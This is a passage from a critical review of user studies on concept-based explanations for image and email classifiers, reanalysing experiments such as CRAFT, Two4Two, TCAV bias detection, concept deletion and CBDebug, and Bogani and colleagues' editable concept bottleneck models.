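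The experiment followed a design from *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021), which had tested heatmaps of influential pixels on 1,150 people. In each of the experiment's three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the model's labels and explanations, then predicted its labels for seven new photographs without explanations. They could look back at the training examples during the test.

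One task used huskies and wolves, with a biased model. Another used leaves that untrained people find hard to classify. The third used two species of fox, and the aim was to understand the model's more complex mistakes. The table gives average accuracy over the three rounds. ACE is an earlier program that finds concepts by grouping segments of pictures.

| Explanation during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Red fox or kit fox |
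|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Best heatmap method for the task | 82.5% | 85.0% | 60.0% |
| ACE | 71.0% | 78.6% | 47.0% |
| CRAFT, concepts only | 84.8% | 84.6% | 52.8% |
| CRAFT, concepts and their locations | 94.5% | 86.1% | 52.2% |

Fel and colleagues divide participants' accuracy with explanations by their accuracy without them, and call this ratio utility. For huskies and wolves, full CRAFT raised accuracy from 61.6% to 94.5%, a utility of 1.53. For leaves, CRAFT raised accuracy by 11 points, but the best heatmap method came within about a point of CRAFT. For foxes, all three groups given concept explanations did worse than the group given no explanation.

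The groups that saw concepts had only 22 to 32 members each. For huskies and wolves, the paper gives a total of 84 participants, but its group sizes add up to 76. Fel and colleagues list new participants for the concept conditions only, so the other scores appear to come from the earlier sample of Colin and colleagues. If so, participants were not randomly assigned to see concepts or no explanation, and the two samples may have differed in other ways. Such differences could hardly explain a gap of 33 points, but they could explain the one-point lead over heatmaps for leaves and perhaps the eight-point deficit for foxes.

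Fel and colleagues also tested whether people could see what the fragments had in common, which measures how coherent the concepts are rather than whether people can predict the model. They showed 73 volunteers sets of five fragments, one of which belonged to a different concept. People who worked in machine learning found the odd one out 70% of the time and the other volunteers 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. When the program split the concepts into narrower ones, the scores rose to 75% and 67%, but only the rise from 61% to 67% was statistically significant. The machine-learning group came from the researchers' own laboratory and company, so familiarity with such pictures may explain its higher scores.

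### Why some of the results are more favourable

The success of CRAFT seems to depend more on the task than on the comparison group. Participants without explanations still saw photographs with the model's labels, which is much the same information that the example group of Ramaswamy and colleagues received, so a weaker comparison group does not explain the result. In the husky experiment, as in the experiments in which people look for a model's bias, there was a bias to discover, and participants who noticed it could apply it to every new photograph. Participants in the scene experiment had no such shortcut and had to check a list of objects in each new picture. The fox results support this reading, because the same kind of explanation in the same design gave no benefit when the model's behaviour was harder to summarise.

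The results of Dubey and colleagues are favourable only in comparison with other lists. Their study had no group that learned from photographs and labels alone, and its participants' 71% accuracy is 21 points above guessing. Ramaswamy and colleagues report a lower accuracy of 64.8% for 8 concepts, but this is almost 40 points above guessing because their participants had four options.

Dubey and colleagues and Fel and colleagues were evaluating methods they had invented, whereas Ramaswamy and colleagues were examining a type of explanation already in use. The first two groups also had many choices to make about tasks, exclusions and competing methods. This makes independent replication of their results more valuable, though it isn't evidence of error.

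### Later work on discovered concepts

In *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery* (2025), Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues asked 41 people recruited through Prolific to look at a photograph with one region highlighted and choose which of five groups of picture fragments the region belonged to. The paper reports participants' "prediction accuracy", but they did not predict a model's output, so the study is not a replication. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) appears to present the original CRAFT experiments again, so it is not a replication either.

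Grobrügge and colleagues propose a method that uses a segmentation model to cut pictures along the outlines of objects. Participants matched the region correctly 70% of the time with its concepts, compared with 43% for ACE and 31% for MCD, which the new method builds on. They called 67% of the new method's concepts recognisable, compared with 46% for ACE and 50% for MCD. The researchers excluded anyone who scored below 20%, the rate expected from guessing, and did not compare their method with CRAFT.

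These results suggest that ACE's poor performance in 2022 was due more to that program than to discovered concepts in general. Even so, participants could not recognise a third of the new method's concepts. The experiment also does not show whether clearer fragments help people predict the model's output, since a person can see that a group of fragments shows human hands without knowing how much hands count towards the label "tailed frog".

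## Experiments in which people look for a model's bias

In the husky experiment of Fel and colleagues, noticing the model's bias helped participants predict the next label. An auditor, by contrast, needs to know which features the model depends on so that she can object to the ones that should not count.

### Planting a bias and checking that the model uses it

Adebayo and colleagues planted misleading cues in images, including stripes, blurred backgrounds and a hospital's tag. They pasted the tag onto the hand x-rays of all the children who had not reached puberty. A network trained to estimate bone age from these x-rays can rely on the tag instead of the bones.

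Adebayo and colleagues tested whether a model used the cue, since the cue's presence in the training data does not prove that it does. They took images without the cue, which the model had assigned to classes other than the one associated with the cue, then added the cue and measured the share that the model moved to the associated class. They called a model faulty if this share was above 85% and sound if it was below 10%.

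With artificial images, researchers can change one attribute and hold everything else fixed. *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?* (Sixt, Schuessler and colleagues, 2022) introduced Two4Two, a program that draws two kinds of abstract animal made of blocks. One pair of legs points inwards on a "Peeky" and outwards on a "Stretchy". In a narrow range between the two, the legs fit either animal, but Peekies are more often blue and Stretchies more often red, so a model gains accuracy by using colour. The shape of the blocks also correlates with the class, but only where the legs already identify the animal. Background and posture are unrelated to the class.

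The researchers trained a network that classified 96.7% of test pictures correctly, then measured how it responded to each attribute.

| Attribute | Predictions that flip when it changes | Share of score change explained by a straight line (R²) | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legs' position | 41.7% | 0.93 | relevant |
| Animal's colour | 7.1% | 0.75 | relevant |
| Shape of blocks | 3.9% | 0.31 | relevant |
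| Posture (bending) | 3.6% | 0.00 | irrelevant |
| Background | 2.6% | 0.01 | irrelevant |

Changing the blocks' shape flips barely more predictions than changing the bending. Shape counts as relevant because rounder blocks tend to shift the score in one direction, whereas bending shifts it either way at random. The answer key is therefore clearly right about the legs, but its answer for the blocks is more a matter of judgement.

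### A plain grid of pictures against highlighted concepts

For their main experiment, Sixt and colleagues recruited 240 people through Prolific, all with an academic degree and fluent English. Participants watched tutorial videos and had to pass comprehension tests. They then marked each of the five attributes as relevant or irrelevant to the model and wrote down their reasons. They earned £0.40 for each correct answer. The researchers randomly assigned 80 people to each of three displays.

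The baseline display was a grid of 50 pictures in five columns, ordered from the model's very certain Peekie classifications to its very certain Stretchie classifications. It contained no explanation beyond the model's output.

The second display used counterfactuals, which are inputs altered so that the model's output changes. The network in this study is invertible, meaning it can turn a picture x into a list of numbers z = φ(x) and turn a list back into a picture. Its score is w · z + b. Adding αw to z changes the score by αw · w, and φ⁻¹(z + αw) is the picture with the new score. Each row showed one animal changing step by step as the score moved from Peeky to Stretchy.

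The third group saw concepts that a program had found by factorising the network's activations, much as CRAFT does. The concepts had no names, and each appeared as two rows of example pictures with a region highlighted. The researchers picked the five concepts that correlated best with the model's score, but the correlations were only 0.21 to 0.34, so even the best concept accounted for about 12% of the variation in the score.

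Sixt and colleagues excluded 48 people whose written answers were copied or showed a serious misunderstanding, which left 192 participants. The table shows the percentage who judged each attribute correctly.

| Display | People | Legs | Colour | Blocks | Background | Posture | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactuals | 62 | 100.0 | 82.3 | 90.3 | 79.0 | 71.0 | 84.5 |
| Baseline grid | 71 | 85.9 | 59.2 | 93.0 | 95.8 | 70.4 | 80.8 |
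| Concepts | 59 | 45.8 | 32.2 | 32.2 | 18.6 | 32.2 | 32.2 |

The concept group scored almost 49 points below the baseline and, on every attribute, did worse than the 50% expected from guessing. Confusion alone would have left its members near 50%. About 81% of them said that the model used the background, which it ignored, and 54% said that it did not use the legs, on which it relied most. The exclusions probably don't explain this result. They removed 21 people from the concept group and only 9 from the baseline group, but removing the people who had misunderstood most badly should have raised the concept group's score.

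Participants' written reasons partly explain their mistakes. Thirty-eight people expected the system to highlight a relevant feature completely and every time. One argued that if the legs mattered, the system would have highlighted only the legs and spine, but it always highlighted at least the whole animal. Another saw the animal highlighted but could not tell whether its colour, shape or rotation was the reason. A highlight marks a place, and these attributes all share it. This explains why people missed the relevant attributes, but it explains less well why four in five of them blamed the background.

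In all three groups, some people looked for a rule without exceptions, a mistake that had little to do with the display. They saw blue animals of both kinds, concluded that colour could not matter, and mostly missed the colour bias. People who thought in terms of tendencies did better. The counterfactuals also misled some participants because the background changed very slightly along each row. Twenty-one people noticed the change, and twelve of them thought the model used it. Counterfactuals helped people find the colour bias, but their overall advantage over the grid was not statistically significant.

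Sixt and colleagues designed the animals to be hard for methods that point at parts of a picture, and they predicted before collecting data that the concept group would do worse than the baseline. They defend the design by arguing that features often overlap in real images, as race and gender do in photographs of faces, which seems fair. The experiment is strong evidence against unnamed, highlighted regions when the features overlap, but much weaker evidence against a concept bottleneck model, which could list "blue" and "round blocks" as separate entries.

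### Cues that nobody has mentioned

Participants in the Two4Two experiment had five possible biases to choose from. Adebayo and colleagues describe a harder case, in which an engineer receives a finished model for detecting arthritis in knee x-rays and has neither a list of possible biases nor any hint that the model relies on a hospital tag.

To imitate her position, they warned one group of participants about possible misleading cues and told the other group nothing. Participants then rated the dog-breed models on the scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some saw TCAV scores, some saw heatmaps, some saw the training images that had most influenced the prediction, and some saw only the predictions. These are the median ratings:

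| What participants saw | Unwarned: sound model | Unwarned: faulty model | Warned: sound model | Warned: faulty model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no explanation led unwarned participants to reject the faulty model. Among warned participants, only those shown TCAV explanations rejected it, and only when the cue was visible.

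That conclusion depends on which ratings count as rejection. With TCAV, people rated the faulty model one point below the sound one whether or not they had been warned. The warning lowered both ratings by a point, which moved the faulty model from undecided to rejected. It may therefore have made people more suspicious of models in general without making them better at telling the two apart, but medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to settle this. The ratings also measure only indirectly whether people found the cue. In their pilot studies, Sixt and colleagues found that people called a model fit for use even when they knew it was biased, so the researchers asked about attributes instead.

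Tests without participants show more clearly why people might miss a model's bias when they use concept-based explanations. For the hand x-rays, Adebayo and colleagues tested six concepts that a radiologist would inspect, such as the wrist and the ulna. With only these concepts, the TCAV scores for the faulty and sound models were too similar to tell apart. TCAV exposed the faulty model once they added "hospital tag" as a concept, but it did not detect a blurred background even when they tested for it.

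A program that discovers concepts by itself would not need an analyst to think of the tag, but the researchers had little success with ACE, which groups pieces of pictures. Its segmentation step isolated the hospital tag in only 25% of the examples they tried and did not work for the stripes or the blur.

The participants included 51 machine-learning researchers and practitioners and 99 people with little or no familiarity with the field. Adebayo and colleagues do not break down the results by experience, so the study cannot show whether practitioners were better at finding the cue.

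### Deleting unwanted concepts

Concept-based explanations seem to work better when people see the concepts by name and remove the ones they dislike. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned trained networks into models that people can edit this way. For each named concept, they compute a vector as in TCAV and measure how far an image's activations extend along it. A linear predictor then adds up the weighted measurements.

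To delete a concept, the user sets its weight to zero. Unlike an intervention, a deletion changes how the model treats every photograph from then on. In one image collection the researchers used, wine glasses often appear with dining tables, so a user could delete "dining table" if it had a large weight for "wine glass".

Thirty people took part in the editing study. On average, they removed 3.65 concepts per scenario and took 34.3 seconds. Without any retraining, their edits achieved nearly half of the improvement that came from fine-tuning the model, and over 80% of what a greedy algorithm achieved by repeatedly removing whichever concept helped most.

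Deletion would be less reliable in the same paper's hybrid version, because a second predictor uses the network's activations directly. Information about the table could still affect the label through that predictor.

Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, obtained worse results from deletion alone. Six computer science graduate students, all unpaid volunteers, reviewed models for two tasks. One was to tell waterbirds from landbirds, with a water or land background as the misleading cue. The other was to tell cats from dogs, with an indoor or outdoor setting as the cue. Each student edited a post-hoc concept bottleneck model with named concepts and PIP-Net, whose concepts are unnamed sets of picture fragments.

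The researchers then retrained the models with a method they call CBDebug. It gives each training image a score for the concepts that the user rejected. A small classifier learns to tell the real pairings of these scores with labels from pairings shuffled at random. If η is its estimate of the probability that a pairing is a shuffled one, the image gets the weight

u = η / (1 − η).

For example, η might be 0.2 for a waterbird on a beach, which is typical of the biased data, and 0.8 for a waterbird on grass, which is unusual. Their weights would then be 0.25 and 4, so the model learns mostly from images in which the background is misleading. CBDebug also blends pictures of rejected concepts, such as bamboo, into some of the low-weight images without changing their labels.

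The table gives accuracy on whichever group of images the model classified worst, which might be waterbirds on land. All of these results depend on the students' choices.

| Model and task | Original | After deletion | Deletion and ordinary retraining | Deletion and CBDebug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named concepts, birds | 25.8% | 13.9% | 33.2% | 51.9% |
| Named concepts, cats and dogs | 84.5% | 73.9% | 84.4% | 89.3% |
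| Picture fragments, birds | 71.9% | 74.4% | 72.5% | 79.4% |
| Picture fragments, cats and dogs | 52.4% | 55.0% | 53.3% | 57.3% |

Deletion made both models with named concepts worse. Enouen and Galhotra suspect that these models, which used only 10 to 30 concepts, relied so heavily on the background that little remained without it. The effect also varied widely between sessions, with standard deviations of 15 to 16 points. Whether deletion helps thus seems to depend on what else the model has learned, which the user can't tell from the names of the concepts she rejects.

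Ordinary retraining often brought the bias back. In the original bird model, "sea", "harbor" and "lake" were among the five most important concepts for waterbirds. After deletion and ordinary retraining, "beach" and "water" were among the top five. The students had seen only the concepts the model was using at the time, so they presumably had no chance to reject the replacements. After CBDebug, the top five concepts were all features of birds.

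Enouen and Galhotra also replaced the students with a language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, which received a description of the task and judged each named concept. CBDebug reached 58.3% on the birds and 87.5% on the cats and dogs with GPT-3.5-turbo's choices, compared with 51.9% and 89.3% with the students' choices. Both differences are small compared with the variation between runs. The paper's largest gain, from 8.7% to 51.3% on a task about hair colour, and its only medical result, on skin lesions, both came from automated feedback alone, so neither is evidence about people. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (2024) also uses vision-language models instead of people to guide the editing.

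### Whether recognising a bad concept is easier than inferring one

These results may conflict because people find it easier to recognise a bad concept than to infer one. Someone who reads "beach" on a list of concepts for identifying birds can reject it at once, whereas participants in Sixt and colleagues' study had to work out from pictures of highlighted animals that the model was using colour. Adebayo and colleagues' ratings partly fit this explanation, since TCAV led people to reject the faulty model only when they had an idea of what to look for.

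Nobody has tested this explanation by giving people the same biased model and varying only whether they must recognise the cue or infer it. The existing studies differ in too many other ways. Sixt and colleagues scored what people believed about the model, while the deletion studies scored the model after the edit. In the deletion studies, a participant who deletes "beach" because she dislikes the word improves the score as much as one who understands the bias. Sixt and colleagues also had a demanding comparison group, which looked for the bias in a sorted grid of predictions. The deletion studies had no such group, and a grid might well have revealed that the model was relying on the water.

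The instructions also differed. Enouen and Galhotra told their students about shortcuts, giving the example of a model that recognises wolves by the surrounding snow, and said that they had deliberately included doubtful concepts in the list. These students had therefore been warned, much like the participants whom Adebayo and colleagues warned.

The students' agreement with each other also counts against the simple version of the explanation. Two students reviewed each trained model. For the unnamed picture fragments, their average agreement was 97.9% on the birds and 82.4% on the cats and dogs. For the named concepts, it was only 51.4% and 44.8%. If bad concepts were easy to recognise by name, agreement should have been higher for the named concepts. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because PIP-Net has 100 to 200 concepts, and if most of them plainly show an animal, two people will easily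 agree on most of them. Still, names do not seem essential. It may matter more that the students had an easier question, which was whether a fragment showed the animal or something else, rather than which of several overlapping attributes had caused a highlight.

GPT-3.5-turbo did about as well as the students on the deletion task from the words alone, without seeing any photographs. It only needed to know that a beach is not part of a bird. Discovering that the bird model depends on beaches at all is harder, and the list gives users that information. This is probably the best argument for named concepts in bias detection, but it holds only if the cue is on the list, and in this experiment the researchers had made sure that it was. With a list of only wings, beaks and tails, users would have missed the bias, as the analyst of the hand x-rays did with the six anatomical concepts.

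### Backgrounds that repeat in every picture

To recognise a concept as bad, people must also mind that the model uses it, and two laboratory experiments at TU Dresden suggest that they often don't. In both, participants judged a simulated AI that classified pictures of people near railway tracks as dangerous or not dangerous. To explain each decision, the system displayed other pictures that supposedly activated it in a similar way. Because the AI was simulated, the researchers could choose exactly what these concept pictures had in common.

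Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, recruited 33 people from the university's participant pool. If the classified picture shows somebody walking on the tracks, a precisely matching set of concept pictures shows other people walking on tracks. Another set might show people doing various things on the tracks, which suggests that the system has learned the general concept of being on the tracks. Alternatively, every picture in a set might show the same wrong action, or the set might show people walking in various positions relative to the tracks. As a lower baseline, some sets matched only in a superficial feature such as clothing.

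Müller expected participants to rate the general version as highly as the precise one and above the version with the wrong action, but they rated it below the precise version and about the same as the one with the wrong action. They were very sensitive to errors about where people were in relation to the tracks, the feature that mattered most, but did not give the system credit for ignoring details. Their ratings are defensible, since what a person is doing on a railway track may well affect the danger.

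Müller and Klausing (2026) removed this ambiguity in *When more precision is worse* by including a clearly irrelevant feature, the scenery behind the person. They recruited 59 novices from the same university's pool. Each classified picture came with five concept pictures. Each of four features matched the classified picture either in all five concept pictures, as it would if the system relied on that feature, or in only two or three. Participants rated how well the system had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

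| Feature | Same in all concept pictures | Varied | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 | 11.6 |
| Direction the person faces | 58.4 | 50.2 | 8.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 | 6.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 | 1.4 |

A careful participant would have given lower ratings when the background repeated, because a system that relies on the background may fail in a new place. On average, participants' ratings hardly changed, and the difference was not statistically significant. Of the 59 participants, 40 showed no preference of at least five points either way, 14 preferred a repeated background, and 5 preferred a varied one. Participants favored a repeated background most when the distance varied, which is when the system seemed to be using the background instead of the danger. In that case, they rated a repeated background significantly higher than a varied one.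 The instruction video had warned them that concept pictures can be too similar and that a system with such pictures may not cope with other images.

Müller and Klausing suggest that participants replaced a hard question with an easier one. Participants may have asked which features matter for danger instead of what the system relied on, and so ignored the background. They may also have noticed that the system used the background and not minded, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Asking participants directly whether the system used the background, as Sixt and colleagues did, would have done so.

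The paper cites Adebayo and colleagues among the studies in which concept explanations helped people detect bias, but the benefit was clear only for participants who had been warned. Real biases are also harder to see than the one in this experiment, where the same background appeared in all five pictures. A real system might favour rural scenes or sunny weather without the same place appearing twice.

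### Why the missing experts matter

None of these studies compares lay participants with domain experts. Sixt and colleagues deliberately avoided the issue by inventing animals, so that everyone could become an expert within minutes. Enouen and Galhotra describe their method as a tool for domain experts, but their six participants were students trained in computer science, not ornithology.

This hardly matters for birds on beaches, but in other fields, as Adebayo and colleagues point out, deciding whether a cue is misleading takes domain expertise. On the skin-lesion task, the candidate concepts included textures such as "dotted" and clinical signs such as "irregular streaks". A lay person has no good way of knowing which of these a model should use, and GPT-3.5-turbo, not a dermatologist, made the choice. Similarly, Müller and Klausing note that train drivers judge danger from the surroundings,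 so a driver might have good reason to want the background kept.

Experts should therefore be better at judging whether a named concept belongs on the list. It is less clear whether they would be better at noticing what a model uses when it isn't listed. If people tend to judge the features instead of the system, as Müller and Klausing suspect, experts could be even more prone to do so because they have firmer views about which features matter.

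## Randomised experiments on lay users' decisions

Someone who makes decisions with a model mainly needs to know whether its current label is right, whereas an auditor wants to know what the model relies on. Bogani and colleagues ran two experiments on lay users' decisions in 2026, with 705 participants making 6,959 decisions. *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* reports an earlier experiment with Blackjack players, which had only 13 people per group.

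### Two tasks and four kinds of support

In the first experiment, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the second, 342 people classified photographs of sparrows as Le Conte's or Savannah. Each task had its own concept bottleneck model with six concepts, three indicating each answer. The bird concepts were visible features such as plain sides or a white throat. The email concepts were harder to define. For example, time pressure indicated fraud, and an "operational tone" indicated a legitimate message.

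The researchers assigned participants at random to one of four groups. The first worked unaided, and the second saw only the model's label. The third also saw six boxes, one per concept, coloured blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it had not. The fourth saw the same boxes and could click one to switch its concept on or off, after which the model recomputed its label. A second click restored the original reading.

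Each participant judged ten items, eight of which the model had classified correctly. Participants got no feedback on their answers. The five most accurate people in each group earned a £5 bonus. Participants with a model were warned in the instructions that trusting it blindly could lower their accuracy.

The researchers chose material that gave the concepts a good chance to help. They removed the senders' addresses from the emails, because a suspicious address would have let people ignore the concepts, and used only photographs that clearly showed all six features. In a real inbox or on a real birdwatching trip, people would also have other clues and would sometimes be unable to check the concepts.

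### Accuracy with each kind of support

| Support | Emails, overall | Sparrows, overall | Sparrows, model right | Sparrows, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% | 74% | about 69% |
| Label only | 81% | 79% | 85% | about 55% |
| Label and fixed concepts | 83% | 82% | 90% | about 50% |
| Label and editable concepts | 83% | 83% | 89% | 60% |
| Always following the model | 80% | 80% | 100% | 0% |

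(The figures marked "about" follow from the other two sparrow columns, and rounding could shift them by about four points.)

For emails, all three groups with a model did significantly better than the unaided group and did not differ significantly from one another. For sparrows, both concept groups beat the unaided group, while the label-only group's six-point lead was not significant. Bogani and colleagues say that concept bottleneck models improved accuracy and label-only support did not. This summary overstates the concepts' importance, because neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group, and the label alone may well have produced most of the gain.

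The last two columns show how the sparrow model affected people's judgement. When the model was right, its label raised accuracy from 74% to between 85% and 90%. When it was wrong, people seem to have done better without it. The unaided group got about 69% of those photographs right, more than any group with a model. None of these differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons, although the gap between the unaided and fixed-concept groups came close (p = .058). The pattern is consistent with overreliance, which the concepts didn't clearly prevent.

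The result was different for emails. When the model got a message wrong, people with fixed concepts, which they could not edit, were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for people with the label only (p = .047). This is the only significant evidence in either experiment that concepts helped people resist a wrong label. People who could edit the concepts did not differ significantly from either of the other groups on these emails.

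Both results about model errors depend on very few items. The sparrow experiment used four misclassified photographs and the email experiment used six misclassified messages. Each participant saw two of the errors in their experiment. The statistical analysis accounted for some items being harder than others, but four photographs are a small sample of the mistakes a model can make.

### When a team beats its model

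In the editable group of the sparrow experiment, people were right on 89% of the eight photographs that the model got right and 60% of the two that it got wrong. Their overall accuracy was therefore

0.8 × 89% + 0.2 × 60% = 71.2% + 12.0% = 83.2%.

The model was right in 80% of cases, so someone who always followed it would have scored 80%. The participants gained 12 points by overruling wrong labels and lost 8.8 by overruling correct ones, finishing 3.2 points ahead of the model. They also did better than the unaided group, so on these averages the team achieved what Bansal and colleagues call complementary performance. But the lead over the model is small, and the planned tests compared the groups with each other, not with the model's 80%.

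The lead also depends on how often the model is wrong. Suppose that a model is right on a share a of cases and that people keep the same two success rates. They beat the model only if

0.89a + 0.60(1 − a) > a,

which requires a to be below 0.60 / 0.71, or about 84.5%. With a model that is right 90% of the time, the same people would score about 86%, four points less than if they had simply accepted every label.

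This matters for the emails because the model that participants saw at 80% accuracy was right on 92.3% of the full test set. People with fixed concepts were right on 68% of its errors and, by the same kind of calculation, about 87% of its correct labels. If those rates held at 92.3% accuracy, people would label about 85% of emails correctly, seven points below the model alone. The gap would probably be smaller in practice, because the researchers deliberately included many difficult emails and people might overrule a more accurate model less often. But the experiments do not show that people working with either model would beat that model alone at every level of accuracy.

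### Whether editing the concepts helped

Bogani and colleagues conclude that these models, particularly their interactive component, can improve team accuracy. But when all participants are included, the editable group did not do significantly better than the label-only group in either experiment. For sparrows, it led by four points (p = .637). That result is compatible with both a slight disadvantage and a doubling of the odds of a correct answer, so it is not good evidence that editing is useless.

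The result is significant after the researchers exclude the people who never edited anything. In the sparrow experiment, these were 30 of the 86 people in the editable group (35%). The remaining 56 were right 86% of the time, compared with 79% for the label-only group (p = .049).

The 56 people who chose to edit may have been more motivated or observant than the others. Random assignment normally makes such differences between groups unlikely, but the researchers removed the less active people from one group and could not remove similar people from the label-only group, because that group had nothing to click on.

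The researchers acknowledge this, but reply that self-selection is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because dropping the non-editors from the email experiment did not bring a comparable improvement. But the exclusion did raise the odds of a correct answer in the editable email group from 1.15 to 1.41 times those in the label-only group, an increase of about 23%. For sparrows, the ratio rose from about 1.39 to 1.89, or about 36%. The email lead remained non-significant, but the two shifts are similar enough that self-selection could explain both. Careful people might also have a bigger advantage with unfamiliar birds than with emails, in which case self-selection alone would produce a larger shift for the birds.

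A comparison between photographs gives the researchers better support. In the editable group, people were right on 88% of the sparrows for which they made at least one edit and 79% of the others. The difference remained significant among the 56 people who edited at some point, so it is not only a difference between people who edit and people who don't. However, participants chose which photographs to edit, and they may have edited mostly when a feature was easy to see and they might have known the species anyway. For emails, accuracy was about the same whether people edited (82%) or not (83%).

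The comparison with the fixed-concept group isolates the effect of editing. The difference was one point for sparrows, and it was not significant with everyone included (p = 1) or after the exclusion (p = .71).

The averages also give a rough estimate of how much self-selection contributed. If the whole editable group scored 83% and the editors 86%, the 30 non-editors must have scored about 78%. Random assignment should have put a similar share of such people in the fixed-concept group, where they would presumably also have scored about 78%, since they would not have used the buttons. For that group to average 82%, its other members must have scored about 84%, only about two points below the editors. These figures are too imprecise to be conclusive, but they suggest that much of the editors' seven-point lead over the label-only group came from who the editors were and from seeing the concepts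 at all.

### What the editors changed

Participants were more likely to change the model's wrong readings than its correct ones. They changed 33% of the wrong readings and 5% of the correct ones for sparrows, and 22% and 9% for emails. Out of 60 readings for each task, people in the editable groups changed an average of 9.6 for sparrows and 6.9 for emails, though a few people made far more edits.

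That still left two-thirds of the sparrow model's wrong readings uncorrected. Even people who edited at some point corrected only about half. Koh and colleagues' simulated users eventually corrected every concept, so their results apply to a far more thorough user than the typical participant here.

Bogani and colleagues attribute the editors' higher accuracy mainly to resisting the model's errors, but trying out changes may have helped people accept correct labels at least as much as it helped them catch wrong ones. Excluding the non-editors raised accuracy from 60% to 65% on photographs the model got wrong and from 89% to 91% on those it got right. Because participants saw four times as many photographs that the model got right, the gain on those adds about 1.6 points to overall accuracy (0.8 × 2), compared with about 1.0 point (0.2 × 5) from the gain on the others. The editors' lead over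 the label-only group was also significant only on photographs the model got right.

### Who failed the attention checks

Another weakness of the sparrow experiment is that the researchers excluded 209 of the 551 people they recruited (38%), compared with 9% in the email experiment. Nearly all of the 209 had failed at least one attention check, a question that tests whether participants are reading the instructions.

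| Group in the sparrow experiment | Failed an attention check | Stayed in the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 130 | 85 |
| Label only | 38 | 85 |
| Fixed concepts | 19 | 86 |
| Editable concepts | 9 | 86 |

About 60% of the unaided group failed, compared with about 9% of the editable group. The researchers suggest that people in the unaided group were not used to seeing text on the screen and so overlooked the instructions hidden in it. That is plausible, but it means the four groups were filtered very differently.

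If the people who passed were more careful than average, the filter selected most strongly for care in the unaided group and least strongly in the editable group. This would make the model's benefit look smaller than it is. If failing depended mostly on the screen layout, the filter would have had little effect on accuracy. Either way, there is no obvious reason to think the exclusions inflated the concept groups' lead.

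The exclusions also affected the random assignment. After the first 400 people, the researchers placed the remaining 151 in whichever groups still needed participants. They report the same results when they analyse only the first 400. That analysis leaves out the later assignments, but the first 400 had to pass the same attention checks, so the difference between the filters remains.

### Confidence and trust

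Participants also rated their confidence in each answer, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 (a guess) to 6 (extreme confidence). For emails, the four groups did not differ. For sparrows, the median was 4 in the editable group and 3 in the unaided group, a significant difference. People with either type of concept display reported fewer pure guesses than unaided people. However, extra confidence is useful only when the answer is correct, and these figures combine right and wrong answers.

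After the task, people who had used a model rated eight statements about it, such as whether they felt safe relying on it. Overall trust did not differ significantly between the groups in either experiment. When the researchers dropped the non-editors, one statement stood out in both experiments. Editors agreed less than people who had seen only the label that "the system can perform the task better than a novice human user."

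Bogani and colleagues suggest that interacting with the concepts partly undermined people's trust in the model's abilities. People who already doubted the model may also have been more likely to edit it. Either way, the doubt was somewhat misplaced, since the model was right 80% of the time, while unaided novices were right on 76% of the emails and 73% of the sparrows.

Mistakes in the displayed concepts might cause such doubt. In an exploratory analysis of the sparrow data, the researchers looked only at photographs the model had classified correctly and counted its wrong concept readings (never more than two). People tended to reject the correct label more often as the number of wrong readings increased when the concepts were fixed, but not when they were editable. The difference between the groups was significant (p = .042), but neither group's trend was significant on its own. Perhaps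 people who could fix a wrong reading saw that the label stayed the same, while those who couldn't had to guess whether the mistake mattered.

### The proposed conditions for a benefit

Based on the two experiments, Bogani and colleagues propose that concept bottleneck models help when people find the task difficult, when the concepts are easy to check, and when people actively use the editing feature. People who already know the answer have little use for an explanation, and people can't correct a concept they don't recognise. Two of the researchers independently checked the concepts for the chosen items and agreed on 90% of the readings for sparrows but only 74% for emails.

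But the experiments cannot show which condition matters, because the tasks differed in several ways. The sparrows were both less familiar and easier to describe with concepts, and one task used pictures while the other used text. To separate the effects of difficulty and clarity, researchers would need to test both clear and vague concepts on an easy task and a hard one. They could test active use by requiring some participants, chosen at random, to review every concept before answering.

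The tasks also differed more in how difficult they felt than in how difficult they were. Unaided people scored 76% on emails and 73% on sparrows, but participants gave the highest confidence rating for 25% of the emails and only 12% of the sparrows. The researchers therefore refer to tasks that people perceive as difficult.

Editing may also have seemed less useful for emails because the email model had less to gain from correct concepts, regardless of how familiar the task was or how vague the concepts were. When the researchers gave the sparrow model the correct concept values for its 59 test photographs, its accuracy rose from 81.4% to 100%. When they did the same with the email model, its accuracy rose only from 92.3% to 93%, so even someone who corrected every email concept would not have improved the model's labels much across the full test set.

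The 100% figure for sparrows arises partly because the dataset gives every image of a species the same concept values, and the researchers chose concepts that differ between the two species. They also checked by eye that the features were visible in the experiment's photographs, so a careful participant had a reasonable chance of correcting the label.

The email result for fixed concepts also does not fit the proposed conditions well. The only significant improvement on the model's errors occurred in the familiar task, with the vaguer concepts and no editing. That improvement only just reached significance, so it may be due to chance, but the same is true of the sparrow editors' lead.

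### Choosing where a classifier looks

Nguyen, Taesiri and colleagues (2024) tested a different form of control in *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look does not always...*. Their bird classifier divides a photograph into a 7 × 7 grid of patches and compares them with patches of similar training photographs. Participants could choose which patches the classifier used. In one example, the classifier mistook a cardinal for a summer tanager when it used only the bird's body, but identified it correctly when the user added the beak. Patches are not concepts, but users face much the same problem, because they change something inside the model, see a new prediction and have to decide what it means.

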